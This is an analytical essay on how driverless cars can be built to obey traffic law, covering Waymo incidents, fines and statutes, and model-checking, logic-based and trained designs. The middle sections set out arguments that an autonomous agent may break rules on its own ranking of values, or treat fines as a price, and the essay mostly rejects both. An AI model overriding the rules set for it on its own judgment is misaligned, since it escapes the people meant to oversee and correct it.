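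An invented example shows how such a system can fail. Suppose 20 assistants look after 800 cars, and each request takes half a minute to answer. On a normal day each car asks for help once an hour, which keeps the assistants busy a third of the time. In a blackout, each car asks for help at every dead traffic light, which it reaches after three minutes of driving. The assistants can answer at most 2,400 requests an hour, or three per car, so each car drives for three minutes and then stands at a light for about 17. An understaffed benefits office also builds up a backlog, but the waiting cars block junctions as well.

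During the traffic break on Interstate 280, officers at the scene overrode the Waymo themselves. Police1 reports that the car then stayed behind their patrol cars and that the Highway Patrol had not communicated with the company about the incident.

California now requires driverless-car companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, but a car travelling at 100 km/h covers more than 800 metres in that time. Dave Cortese, a state senator, has also introduced a bill to limit how many vehicles one remote operator may monitor. "If you don't have a driver in the car, where is the nearest human?" he asks in CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*.

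Prakken's claim therefore holds for decisions the car must make within seconds. A person can still help with slower ones, such as how to get round a parked lorry. But unlike an official in a benefits office, who saw every case, a remote assistant may see only those in which the car requests help. If the car misclassifies a patrol car as slow traffic, nothing triggers a request.

### The next few seconds

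Lawyers mostly deal with past events. When they look ahead, for example to draft a contract or decide on a permit, they consider conduct in the more distant future, and often a whole class of acts. A self-driving car evaluates a single act that it may carry out almost at once. Prakken concludes that such a car has no problems of evidence "in the legal sense".

That qualification matters, because the car has plenty of doubts about the facts. It just can't resolve them as a court would. If a prosecutor cannot prove that a driver ignored a police officer, the court acquits her, even if she probably did it. A car that is unsure whether the figure at the roadside is an officer has no burden of proof to fall back on. It has to compare the consequences of the two possible mistakes:

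```
stop if  p × h > (1 − p) × c

p = probability that an officer is ordering the car to stop
h = harm done by driving past a real order
c = harm done by stopping for nothing
```

Suppose that ignoring a real order to stop is 50 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily. The car should then stop if there is more than a 1 in 51 chance (about 2%) that the order is real. On a motorway, where an unnecessary stop is dangerous, ignoring a real order might be only four times as bad, so the car should stop only if the chance is above 20%. Both figures are too low for a criminal court to convict a driver.

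Some duties also depend on future events, such as the duty not to block a junction. The car doesn't have to resolve disputes about the past, as a court does, but it has to predict whether the traffic ahead will move on before it enters. A judge knows afterwards whether it did. If the car enters with a 95% chance of getting clear, it will block the junction about once in 20 such entries.

The contrast between single acts and classes of acts is weaker than it looks, because a designer who sets the braking rate for yellow lights decides thousands of future cases at once, much as the drafter of a regulation does. Prakken's description fits the moment of driving, but people make many of the legal judgements months earlier, when they choose the car's policies. The field's experience with drafting rules and testing them for conflicts is still relevant to that work.

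### Explaining a U-turn

In 2016 Prakken wrote that autonomous systems have "no need" to explain their decisions, because only lawful behaviour matters. A year later he wrote that there was "less need". He suggests that if something goes wrong and the case reaches court, a log file of the system's internal actions may be enough. He infers that machine learning may suit a car better than a judge, because even the developers may be unable to explain the system's results, and a car does not have to give reasons.

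In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a driverless Waymo make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that they could not issue a ticket without a human driver, so they told the company about the "glitch". California's tickets counted against a person's driving licence. Arizona and Texas had already changed their laws so that police could cite a driverless vehicle's registered owner.

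Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer of an autonomous vehicle. Under the procedure in California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), after a traffic stop the officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration and insurance papers, or gives it to a company representative at the scene. The manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can lose its permit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, the DMV reviews each incident, investigates where necessary and decides what the company must put right.

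This procedure does not require the car to explain itself, but the manufacturer's engineers need to know why it made an illegal U-turn. The notice goes to the manufacturer because, as DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman explains, the manufacturer has to correct the behaviour. The car may have missed a sign, relied on an old map, or recognised the ban and ranked it below reaching its passenger. Each fault needs a different repair, and a log of speeds and steering angles would look the same for all of them.

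A useful log therefore also records the facts as the car represented them, which rules it applied and which alternatives it rejected. A car with separate components for recognition and planning can store much of this information. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering may never produce it. Prakken is right that the car need not produce justifications while it drives, but he gives too little weight to the log. The company may have to explain the car's behaviour later, and whether it can depends on how it built the car.

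### Other people's interests

Prakken expects less need for argument on the road because there is no opponent, but people's interests still conflict there. Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* describes a California driver who said that two Waymos had cut her off and kept her from moving for nearly 50 minutes. In Austin, as many as five Waymos blocked police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting in which four people died. In a lawsuit, these people could have presented their side before anyone decided, but as Digital Trends' *Waymo’s driverless cars keep getting parking tickets in Austin* points out, an empty car has no driver to wave down, argue with or ask to move.

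An opponent in court also raises facts that the other side has overlooked. A trapped motorist could try to do this by sounding her horn and pointing, but that helps only if the car can interpret her signals or a remote assistant is watching. Otherwise, her 50 minutes count only if a designer anticipated people in her position and gave their time some weight. The designer has a commercial reason to think of the passenger first, because the passenger is the paying customer.

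Prakken is right that the car has nobody to persuade while it drives. But during its design, somebody should argue for the cyclists, residents and fire crews who will share the road with it and have no contract with its maker.

### Routine cases in large numbers

Most of what a self-driving car does is legally simple. It has to get from A to B within the traffic rules, not decide who is liable for an accident. Prakken compares this to the routine work of public administration and asks whether this simplicity makes classification easy enough for the machine to do entirely by itself.

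How often a self-driving service meets legally hard situations depends on the number of trips as well as the proportion that are hard. Jian and colleagues note that Waymo reported more than 14 million trips in 2025. If only one trip in 10,000 included a hard situation, such as an ambiguous gesture from a police officer, Waymo would still face about 1,400 a year, or almost four a day. A person who makes 1,000 trips a year would meet one about every ten years and could treat it as a curiosity, but the company would have to handle them as a regular part of its business.

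Hard cases also occur together. A blackout or a large fire puts many self-driving cars in the same unusual situation just when the people who might help are busiest.

A benefits official could set aside an unusual application, but a car has to detect unusual cases without help. Prakken is right about the proportion of routine cases, but a fleet needs a procedure for the others from its first year. A car can also break the law when the legal question is routine, such as whether to stop at a red light. Popular Science cites a CNN analysis that found hundreds of driverless cars running red lights, driving into oncoming traffic or making other potentially dangerous manoeuvres.

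### Driving by more than the law

The older programs had a purely legal task. Even when a judge considers fairness or common sense, she does so to reach a legal conclusion. A car's main purpose is to take somebody somewhere, and Prakken concludes that its behaviour should be "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed". Legal rules are then one consideration along with social conventions, people's goals and common sense, and these sometimes override the law.

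He gives two examples of illegal driving that most people accept. A car might keep up with a queue in which everybody is driving a few miles per hour over the limit, or pass a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden, if nothing is coming the other way. His 2016 paper adds a pedestrian who crosses on red at night with no traffic in sight, and a university that admits a student who missed a strict deadline for a silly reason.

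Prakken regards the reasoning as logically the same as for a general exception clause. The car follows the rule unless the situation falls under some broad exception, and the logic is the same whether that exception is legal or merely social. He is right about the logic, but only a legal exception is a defence in court. A driver who was speeding because everybody else was has to rely on the officer's leniency.

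He also weakens his case in his 2017 paper by observing that ethical reasons for breaking a traffic rule usually fall under a legal exception already, as in the journey to hospital. He adds that traffic law and traffic ethics rest on the same values of safety and efficiency. If so, for a car that applies the whole law, including its exceptions, obeying the law will seldom conflict with doing right. Convenience and custom are most of what the law leaves out, and they are weaker reasons for breaking it.

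### When a rule defeats its own purpose

Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *Rules are Made to be Broken*, make a stronger case for disobedience. They criticise two common ways of controlling software agents. One is to make the forbidden act impossible, as a town does when it puts bollards at a park entrance to keep vehicles out. If someone in the park has a heart attack, the bollards also stop the ambulance. The rule was meant to keep people in the park safe, but enforcing it here may kill one of them.

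The other way is to give agents a set of rules, usually with sanctions for breaking them. Rules also fail in situations their writers did not foresee, and a sanction then makes matters worse by discouraging the agent from doing what the situation requires. Bench-Capon and Modgil also point out that a rule designed for a world in which everybody obeys may give poor results when others don't. The speeding queue is a possible example. The car should keep to the limit if every other driver does, but if it alone slows down, the drivers behind may start to overtake.

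One proposal is that agents should fall back on the values behind the rules. The agent considers which values each possible act would promote or harm, treats these as arguments for and against the act, and settles conflicts by ranking the values. For example, a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry could use this method to decide whether to cross the solid line. Crossing saves other people's time. The ban on crossing protects oncoming traffic, but if the car can see that the other lane is empty for 500 metres, crossing does that value little harm. A rule that only counts the seconds spent over the line would not take the empty lane into account.

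The result depends heavily on how one describes the values, as Bench-Capon and Modgil show with the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. The ant stores food all summer while the grasshopper sings, and in winter the grasshopper begs for some. If one describes the choice as the ant's pleasure against the grasshopper's life, the ant ought to share. But one can also describe refusing as justice, since the grasshopper knew winter was coming, and sharing as compassion. Refusing is then easier to defend, although the facts are the same. A car manufacturer could similarly describe a passenger's hurry as "efficient traffic", a purpose Dutch law recognises, and rank it accordingly.

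Bench-Capon and Modgil would take the ranking from court decisions and from the stories a society tells. They think some diversity among agents may be useful if these sources allow several rankings, because a single ranking would impose the designer's view of morality on every agent. That diversity may suit software agents with different social roles, but on a road it could lead two identical cars to respond differently to the same solid line.

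The ambulance example is a good argument against bollards but a weaker one for breaking the law, because most legal systems would let the ambulance in through an exemption for emergency vehicles or a defence of necessity. A machine therefore needs to be physically able to depart from a rule, since the law sometimes permits or requires it. This does not mean the machine should depart from the law whenever its own ranking of values favours doing so.

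### The price of a parking ticket

An agent may also break a rule and accept the sanction as "a reasonable price to pay". Bench-Capon and Modgil distinguish sanctions meant to deter from those that work as compensation, such as library fines. A library may not mind if a reader keeps a book for an extra week and pays for it. There are some figures from robotaxis on what happens when a company is fined for bad parking.

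*Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) gives the total number of tickets in San Francisco since January 2025. Popular Science reports the number for 2024, and Digital Trends describes the records from Austin, where Waymo arrived that year.

| City and period | Parking tickets | Fines | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2024 | 589 | $65,065 | $110 |
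| San Francisco, January 2025 to 17 July 2026 | 8,309 | $957,008 | $115 |
| Austin, from 2024 to summer 2026 | 83 | $9,325 | $112 |

Dnistran reports in *Waymo's Robotaxis Have A Parking Problem* that, according to a Waymo spokesperson, the company pays fines like any other driver and may contest those it considers wrong. The figures do not show that Waymo planned any of these offences. Its cars may have misread the kerb, and its fleet has grown.

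They do show how cheap such a plan would be. Suppose wardens ticket one illegal stop in 50. At $115 a ticket, each illegal stop would cost the company $2.30 on average. If its software assigned a value of $3 to sparing a passenger a short walk, it would stop illegally every time. But the city did not mean to sell permission to park. The largest fine in Austin, $519, was for occupying a space reserved for disabled drivers, and Waymo's payment did not help a driver who needed that space.

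California's notices of noncompliance carry no fine, so they don't put a price on moving violations. They go on a record that the DMV can use when deciding whether a company keeps its permit. Philip Koopman, quoted by Speedway Media, thinks a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, while a record of violations lets the DMV act on patterns. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, describes the system in Popular Science as an indirect form of enforcement. The notices can deter companies only if the DMV is willing to restrict one that often breaks minor rules.

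### Equal treatment, predictability and repetition

The simplest objection to rule-guided cars is that the law should apply equally to them and to human drivers. "They should be treated like any other licensed driver," says Gregory Keating, a law professor at the University of Southern California, in Popular Science. If a human driver risks a ticket for crossing a solid line, a company should not be able to permit its cars to cross it.

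Equality can also support the opposite conclusion. Police commonly overlook a human driver who is 5 mph over the limit, so a company could claim the same tolerance for its robotaxis. But an officer grants that tolerance after seeing the particular case, and can refuse it in fog or outside a school. A company that programs its cars to drive 5 mph over the limit counts on leniency in advance for every journey, and so in effect raises the speed limit for itself.

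Critics in California, by contrast, complained that driverless cars were treated more leniently than human drivers. The original bill would have let police ticket driverless cars, but legislators weakened it late in the process. Peter Finn of the Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, called the result a "courtesy note" and said ordinary Californians would like one too.

Predictability is a further reason to keep to the rules. Prakken cites the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick for the view that "reasoning from first principles" is undesirable in traffic, because people need clear rules to coordinate quickly. Bench-Capon and Modgil want agents to reason this way when something unexpected happens. Nobody else has to guess the outcome when there is one ambulance in a park, but drivers at a busy junction rely on what the others will do and cannot see how a car ranks its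 values.

Following custom can also make a car predictable. If all the traffic is doing 70 in a 65 mph zone, a car doing 65 surprises other drivers. That is the best argument for matching their speed, but it is limited, because a car can usually stay in the slow lane at the legal speed, which California's rule against impeding traffic allows.

A fleet also repeats its decisions. Of the 83 parking citations in Austin, more than 60 were for tow-away zones, which Digital Trends takes as a sign of a fleet-wide weakness. Suppose crossing a solid line to pass a stopped vehicle leads to a collision once in 100,000 times. A driver who does it five times a year will probably never have a collision that way, but a fleet that does it 1,000 times a day will have one about every 100 days.

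If human drivers made the same 1,000 crossings a day at the same risk, there would be just as many collisions. But a flaw in the software, such as a tendency to overlook motorcycles, affects every car. The company can also foresee the collisions, whereas each driver can honestly believe that her own crossing will be safe. But one correction can reach the whole fleet, an advantage that Waymo often stresses.

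Together, these objections are enough to rule out illegal driving for convenience. They are less persuasive when following the rule leads to an absurd result, such as waiting behind the broken-down lorry all afternoon. But people have time to act in that situation. A remote assistant can look at the road, decide whether to send the car across the line, and answer for the decision. If the problem recurs, the legislature can write an exception that also applies to human drivers.

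Bench-Capon and Modgil quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that wise people consider important moral questions deeply, then turn their answer into a fairly general rule they can reuse with less thought. His advice fits this arrangement because the deep thinking about how a car should act belongs before it goes on the road.

### What the statutes require

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if the vehicle can travel autonomously, "safely" and "legally". It travels legally if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", which is roughly anything that would be an offence if a person were driving. The company responsible for the vehicle's driving may face sanctions when an infraction occurs.

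The test allows a low risk of infractions, since no car could drive perfectly, but it does not give permission to commit them. A car that sometimes misreads a speed sign may pass. A car programmed to keep up with speeding traffic will commit an infraction every time the traffic speeds, and it is hard to see how that risk could be acceptably low. The Act gives no figure for "acceptably low", so engineers must turn yet another vague term into a number. The planned statement of safety principles may not help, because the Act ties it to the "safely" part of the test.

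Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but a copy from that August marks the section as prospective, meaning not yet in force. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* (2025), a summary by the law firm SHMA, describes the provisions it covers as still not in force. The government's consultation on the safety principles, *Automated Vehicles*, leaves the details of the authorisation process to a further consultation.

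UN Regulation No. 157 is stricter on its face. It requires an active system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where the car is driving, and does not mention an acceptable risk of breaking them. It also provides no way to choose between conflicting rules, so a manufacturer has to find the answer in national law.

Since July 2021, section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, or StVG) has required a car with an autonomous driving function to comply with traffic rules by itself. If it cannot continue without breaking one, it must enter a "minimal-risk condition", which normally means stopping in the safest available place with its hazard lights on. It then proposes a manoeuvre to the "technical supervisor", a person who monitors it from elsewhere, and sends the data needed to assess the situation. The supervisor decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. If the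 supervisor orders one that would endanger people, the car must refuse and remain in the minimal-risk condition.

Behind the broken-down lorry, a car under this law would stop, send a supervisor a proposal to cross the solid line and wait for an answer. The car works out what is possible and a person decides whether to depart from the rule, which is close to how the program and the official used to divide the work. This arrangement depends on having enough supervisors. In a blackout like San Francisco's, a car that stopped to check would join the same queue, unless it could apply the rule for dead traffic lights without asking.

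## Three ways to build a vehicle that keeps to traffic law

Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a driverless car to comply with traffic rules by itself, but leaves it to the manufacturer to work out how. Prakken distinguishes three designs:

- In regimentation, engineers design the car so that it cannot produce the forbidden behaviour, and check this before it goes on the road.
- In run-time legal reasoning, the car contains the traffic rules and works out what they require as it drives.
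- In training, the car learns lawful driving from examples, and its software need not contain any legal rule.

He argues that all three designs need a formal version of traffic law. In 2017, writing one took a great deal of manual work. Language models can now read the legal text directly, so his claim needs testing again.

### Regimentation: checking every case in advance

A speed limiter is the simplest kind of regimentation. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* describes an early version by Charles Adler, who embedded magnetic plates in the road. When a car drove over the plates, they activated its speed governor, which slowed the car to 24 km/h.

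A limiter controls a single number, but whether a self-driving car may enter a junction depends on what other road users are doing. Prakken cites Jan Broersen's 2014 proposal to verify such behaviour by model checking. The engineer describes the car's decision program and its surroundings as a set of possible states and the steps between them, and specifies a property that should always hold. The model checker then works through every state the car can reach. It either confirms that the property holds in all of them or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that ends in a violation.

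Suppose a car at a stop sign enters the junction as soon as it has seen that nobody is there. The property is that the car and a cyclist are never in the junction together. The model checker finds this counterexample:

| Step | Car | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waits at the line and sees an empty junction | One cell away from the junction |
| 2 | Enters the junction | Enters the junction |

In an ordinary simulation, the fault appears only if a cyclist happens to arrive at that moment, but the model checker tries every arrival time. The engineer can then make the car wait for anyone who could reach the junction in the next step, and run the check again.

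*A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, published by Gleifer Vaz Alves, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher in 2021, applies the method to rules for road junctions. A single car moves on a nine-by-nine grid with stop signs and other road users. The model leaves out speed and trajectory, and the grid is small partly because model checking scales badly. If the car and two other road users can each be in any of the 81 cells, there are about 531,000 arrangements. With five other road users there are about 280 billion, not counting signals or directions of travel.

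### A rule as a formula

Many traffic rules concern the order and timing of events, and temporal logic has symbols for these. G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "at some moment from now on". A time limit can follow the symbol, so F[0,5] means "at some moment within the next five seconds". The rule that a car must restore a safe gap after another driver cuts in then looks like this:

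```
G ( cut_in → F[0,5] safe_gap )
```

The formula means that at every moment of the drive, if a vehicle cuts in, the gap is safe at some moment within the next five seconds. The designer chooses the five-second limit.

To check a trajectory, a program needs the gap at each moment. Suppose a safe gap is 28 metres throughout and another vehicle cuts in at second 1:

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
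|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 20 m | 21 m | 23 m | 26 m | 29 m | 32 m |

The program checks seconds 1 to 6 for a gap of at least 28 metres, finds one at second 5, and reports that the trajectory complies. With a limit of three seconds, it would check only up to second 4 and report a violation.

A variant called signal temporal logic gives a margin instead of a yes or no. It takes the largest gap within the time allowed and subtracts the required 28 metres. For this trajectory, the margin is +4 metres with the five-second limit and −2 metres with the three-second limit, so the gap is two metres too short under the stricter limit. Manas and colleagues think such margins are useful for vague rules, because a planner can aim to stay well clear of the boundary.

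A programmer could easily overlook that the formula requires only one safe moment. The car could get too close again at second 7 without violating it, so the programmer needs another formula to prevent that. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* treats how to match formulas to the law's intent as an unresolved problem. It proposes combining model checking with equivalence verification, which tests whether two formal versions always agree. This will catch a mistake in one version, but not a misreading of the law that both versions share.

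Regimentation can handle exceptions and rule conflicts that the designers know about and settle beforehand, and vague terms once somebody has chosen a number for them. When a rule changes, the engineers have to change the formula and repeat the check. A model checker can't determine which faults are emergencies, so somebody has to mark them in the model first. The proof also covers only the model, which doesn't include the case where the cameras miss the cyclist.

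### Reasoning: Queensland's overtaking rules

A car that reasons about the law as it drives does not need its designers to work out every situation in advance. In 2020 Hanif Bhuiyan, Guido Governatori and colleagues put Queensland's overtaking rules into defeasible deontic logic. This is the defeasible logic that ranked the officer's signal above the ban on blocking junctions, with labels for what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. In much simplified form, the basic rule looks like this:

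```
r1:  there is a vehicle ahead               ⇒  forbidden to overtake
r2:  clear view of approaching traffic
     and able to overtake safely            ⇒  permitted to overtake
r2 > r1
```

If a car is behind a slow lorry on a straight, empty road, both rules apply and r2 prevails, so the car may overtake. If a bend hides the road ahead, the program cannot prove that the view is clear, so only r1 applies and overtaking is forbidden. If the car overtakes anyway, the labels let the program record both "the car is overtaking" and "overtaking is forbidden" as a breach of the law, without contradiction.

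Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, describe how the Queensland group tested this system. The program took its facts from an ontology, a structured vocabulary for the vehicles and their surroundings. The group simulated overtaking scenarios, had the program determine whether overtaking was safe, and brought in experts to interpret the simulations. This tests whether the formal rules are right when the facts are known, but not whether a car can establish those facts.

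The wording of the rules was also a problem. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2022) list "approaching traffic", "clear view" and "safely overtake" among the expressions a car can hardly follow without further interpretation. For example, if overtaking takes ten seconds, and the car and an oncoming vehicle both travel at 100 km/h, the gap between them closes by about 560 metres, so a "clear view" must extend at least that far. However good its logic, a car whose sensors reach 300 metres could never lawfully overtake at that speed.

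The group later addressed this in *Traffic rules compliance checking of automated vehicle maneuvers* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and two colleagues, 2024), which sets out a framework that identifies which rules and expressions need more interpretation and then checks a vehicle's behaviour against the rules.

### A separate adviser for the Highway Code

Collenette and colleagues wrote the British Highway Code as a separate module, RoTRA (Rules of the Road Advisor), that any manufacturer's software can query. They went through the Code's 307 rules and left out those that make no sense for a self-driving car, such as the advice not to wear tinted glasses in poor visibility. They still ended up with 313 Prolog rules, because one rule of the Code may need several in Prolog.

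A query has three parts: the context (either "standard" or "emergency"), what the car believes about its surroundings, and what it intends to do. The test for whether a rule applies is short:

```
rule r applies in situation s if
     beliefs(r)     ⊆  beliefs(s)
and  intentions(r)  ⊆  intentions(s)
and  context(r)     =  context(s)
```

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. A rule for red lights might require the belief that the light is red and the intention to approach it. The rule applies if the car reports both, whatever else it reports. If the car has not detected that the light is red, RoTRA does not apply the rule.

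RoTRA labels each instruction "must" if it has legal force and "should" if the Code only recommends it. Suppose a car drives out of a foggy area with its fog lights on. RoTRA returns four "must" instructions: switch off the fog lights, be considerate, drive with care and attention, and do not drive dangerously. The car can carry out the first at once, but the other three require judgement that RoTRA does not provide.

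Translating the Code by hand introduced at least one error. Rule 226 requires headlights in seriously reduced visibility and adds that drivers "may also use" fog lights. RoTRA's version turns this permission into a recommendation that the car *should* use them, so a car that follows all recommendations would switch on its fog lights every time.

Collenette and colleagues tested RoTRA in a simple simulated grid world. One car obeyed every instruction. Another, called "morally bankrupt", obeyed only the "must" instructions and otherwise tried to finish as fast as possible.

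| Test | Car that obeys everything | Car that obeys only the musts |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | Obeys the light | Obeys the light |
| Overtaking | Overtakes safely and returns to the left lane | Overtakes safely and stays in the overtaking lane |
| Right turn | Waits for oncoming traffic | Turns in front of oncoming traffic |

A third car, which also asked for advice about the situation it expected next, drove no differently from the first.

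Collenette and colleagues say that the second car was, strictly speaking, driving legally, but that it violated the instructions to be considerate and to drive with care. Those instructions are musts in their own program, RoTRA, so the car broke the law as RoTRA represents it. The car had no way to turn "be considerate" into a manoeuvre. The first car could do so by following the more specific recommendations, which is a good reason for a machine to treat them as binding most of the time.

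*Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* argued in 2021 that legal reasoning inside a moving car would take too much computing time. RoTRA answered a query in about a thousandth of a second on a desktop computer from 2020. That is fast enough, but RoTRA leaves the harder work to the car, which has to rank an officer's signals above signs, and signs above ordinary rules, and find and resolve any conflicts between RoTRA's instructions.

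The "emergency" context has a similar gap. Most rules in the Code do not apply in emergencies, so a car that reports an emergency receives only the few that do. The car itself decides whether there is an emergency, and RoTRA cannot check that decision.

### Rules that people can read

Few lawyers can check a Prolog program for mistakes like the one about fog lights. So in *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) write the rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can run as Prolog. (This is Galileo Sartor, not the Giovanni Sartor who wrote about compiled exceptions.) They cover Rules 170 to 183 of the Highway Code, on junctions, and stay as close as they can to its text. They want human drivers and self-driving cars to work from the same rules.

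Their simulation has three roads and two junctions, one with traffic lights and one with stop signs. Cars, ambulances and pedestrians move through it. The vehicles can drive without the legal rules, much as people can. They query the rules to find out whether a manoeuvre is allowed.

The system handles violations in two stages. A monitor, which stands in for a camera or a police officer, covers one stretch of road and detects only the light and each vehicle's position and speed. If a vehicle has a red light and is not stopped, the monitor records a potential violation. A second program, the validator, then applies the full rules to check whether the vehicle was allowed to enter the junction. The system classes an ordinary car's violation as punishable and an ambulance's as "mitigated", because the ambulance was allowed to enter. The label is unfortunate because it suggests a milder offence,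 when an ambulance that lawfully crosses on red has committed none.

Sartor and colleagues demonstrate the system on such scenes but do not measure its accuracy. They assume the sensors are correct, and they leave a fuller treatment of exceptions and rule priorities to later work. Phrases in the Code such as "take extra care" need commonsense rules that the Code doesn't supply.

Of the three designs, the reasoning design is the easiest to update when the law is amended, because an engineer can replace the module without changing the rest of the car. It can also handle exceptions and conflicts if the module ranks its rules. Vague terms still need thresholds. The design does little to address open texture or commonsense knowledge, and all three research groups supplied ready-made facts.

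### Training: learning from people who drive

Most driving models today learn from data, according to Jian and colleagues. Google's project already worked this way in March 2016, when it reported that it gave its car basic abilities and then a great deal of practice (quoted in Prakken).

In the simplest form of training, developers record what the sensors registered and what a human driver did next. A neural network receives the sensor data and predicts the driver's steering and braking. A program measures the difference between the prediction and what the driver did, then slightly adjusts the network's connections to reduce that difference. After many millions of adjustments, the predictions are good enough to drive the car.

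The network learns to do what drivers do, which is not always what the law requires. Suppose that of 1,000 drivers who pass a stop sign at a quiet junction, 300 stop and 700 roll through at 5 km/h. If the network predicts the average speed, the car will roll through at 3.5 km/h, which no driver did. If it chooses in proportion to the examples, it will break the law seven times out of ten. If it always picks the most common behaviour, it will break the law every time, although only 70% of the drivers did.

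Manas and colleagues make a related point about models that predict other road users. A model trained on human driving reflects how often people obey each rule, so it will predict that drivers stop at red lights, because nearly everybody does. Designers want this from a model that predicts other drivers. However, a car's own driving policy trained on the same recordings will learn to stop at red lights but treat stop signs as optional.

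Developers can remove the rolling stops from the recordings, or let the network practise in a simulator and subtract points for each offence. Either way, they need something that recognises an offence, and with millions of recordings it has to be a program.

Trained behaviour comes without a proof, so developers have to test it. By a standard statistical rule, a car that handles 300 stopped school buses without an error could still have a true error rate as high as 1% (at the usual 95% confidence level). Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 buses without an error, and developers would have to restart the count after each change to the network.

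Training has nearly the opposite strengths to the other two designs. A network can learn from examples how far behind another vehicle drivers dip their headlights, including on hills and in rain, so nobody has to choose a distance in metres. It also picks up a good deal of commonsense knowledge. But it learns little about exceptions that rarely occur in the recordings, it resolves conflicts the way most drivers do, and it cannot learn a new rule from people who drove under the old one.

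### From the text of the law to instructions for one scene

A learner driver also has to pass a theory test, and Jian and colleagues point out that trained cars have no equivalent. Their method, published in April 2026, is meant to supply the missing knowledge by looking up tagged provisions and listing what Chinese law requires and forbids in a given scene.

The method uses 227 tags arranged as a tree, such as "road", "intersection" and, below that, "T-intersection". People first assigned tags to each of the 310 legal provisions, and the system then learns to do this itself. A language model receives a provision and a tag, and answers yes or no to whether the tag fits the provision. For each tag, the system learns a short string of numbers, as long as 20 word-pieces, and adds it to the model's input without changing the model itself.

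When a scene comes in, the system collects its tags and the broader tags above them. It compares all of these with each provision's tags, using the same subset test that RoTRA used four years earlier. The language model then sorts each retrieved provision into duties and bans, and rewrites it as an instruction. The system uses tags because a keyword search for a scene with roadworks may find the general speed limits and miss the special limit for work zones.

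For the main test, Jian and colleagues used 5,897 scenes from OnSite, a public collection based on videos of risky driving and on roadside cameras. They split the scenes wherever a feature of the road changed and merged identical pieces, leaving 896 combinations of tags. They wrote the correct requirements for these by hand and adapted each baseline to the task. Every method used Qwen3-8B, a small language model.

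| Method | Share of correct tags found | Share of assigned tags that were correct | Score for duties | Score for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.234 | 0.152 |
| Model with further training | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.265 | 0.235 |
| Model with a text search | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.364 | 0.321 |
| Model with a graph-based search | 0.866 | 0.037 | 0.314 | 0.390 |
| Method with learned tags | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.733 | 0.772 |

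The model alone found nearly all the correct tags, but it assigned about four wrong tags for every correct one. For example, it often tagged a provision about traffic lights with "intersection" or "crosswalk" when the provision mentioned neither. After further training, it assigned so few tags that it missed most of the correct ones. The model did well when Jian and colleagues gave it ordinary driving-test questions, so it had learned the rules but could not identify which of them applied to a scene.

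The abstract reports gains of 36.9% for duties and 38.2% for bans. These are percentage-point differences between the new method's scores and the best baseline's (0.733 minus 0.364 for duties), and in relative terms the scores roughly doubled.

The scores in the last two columns measure shared wording, which is a weak test of legal accuracy. If the correct answer is "give way to traffic from the right" and the system produces "give way to traffic from the left", six of the seven words match and the score is 0.86. That is higher than the method's average, even though the answer could cause a collision. Jian and colleagues also measure matching pairs of neighbouring words and similarity of meaning. The method's scores on these are lower, but it still leads on both. A larger model might have narrowed the gap.

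A more basic limit is that the output has only two lists, one for duties and one for bans. Article 13 RVV, which releases drivers from keeping right in a traffic jam, would fit in neither. Nor would Article 84, which ranks an officer's instructions above signs and rules. The method combines the requirements from all the provisions it retrieves but has no step for deciding which provision prevails. It therefore does little about exceptions and rule conflicts, the two problems that the field of AI and law handles best.

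### A learned planner with a monitor

Since the designs fail in different places, engineers often combine them. In a common arrangement, a neural network proposes several trajectories and a monitor rejects those that break a formal rule. If none remain, a backup system takes over and usually stops the car.

The monitor can only choose among the trajectories it receives. Suppose the network has learned from the drivers at the quiet junction, and each trajectory it proposes has a 70% chance of rolling past the stop sign. If it proposes ten independent trajectories, the chance that all ten roll past is about 3%. But a network that always proposes small variations on the most common behaviour will propose ten rolling stops. The monitor will reject them all, and the car will depend on its back-up system at every stop sign.

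A vehicle can also apply the rules before it plans. Manas and colleagues describe a system by Han and others that recognises the situation, looks up the relevant rules in a database and removes unlawful manoeuvres from the planner's options. In a no-passing zone, for example, the planner cannot choose to overtake. This avoids the wasted proposals, but if the system misidentifies the zone, it removes a lawful option or leaves an unlawful one.

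Another combination uses formal rules to help a network predict offences by other vehicles. Gressenbuch and Althoff wrote traffic rules in temporal logic and calculated the margin by which each nearby vehicle was complying. They trained a network on these margins to predict which vehicles were about to break a rule. For example, if a vehicle approaches a stop line too fast, its margin shrinks well before it crosses the line. According to Manas and colleagues, tests on motorway data showed better predictions of events such as illegal lane changes.

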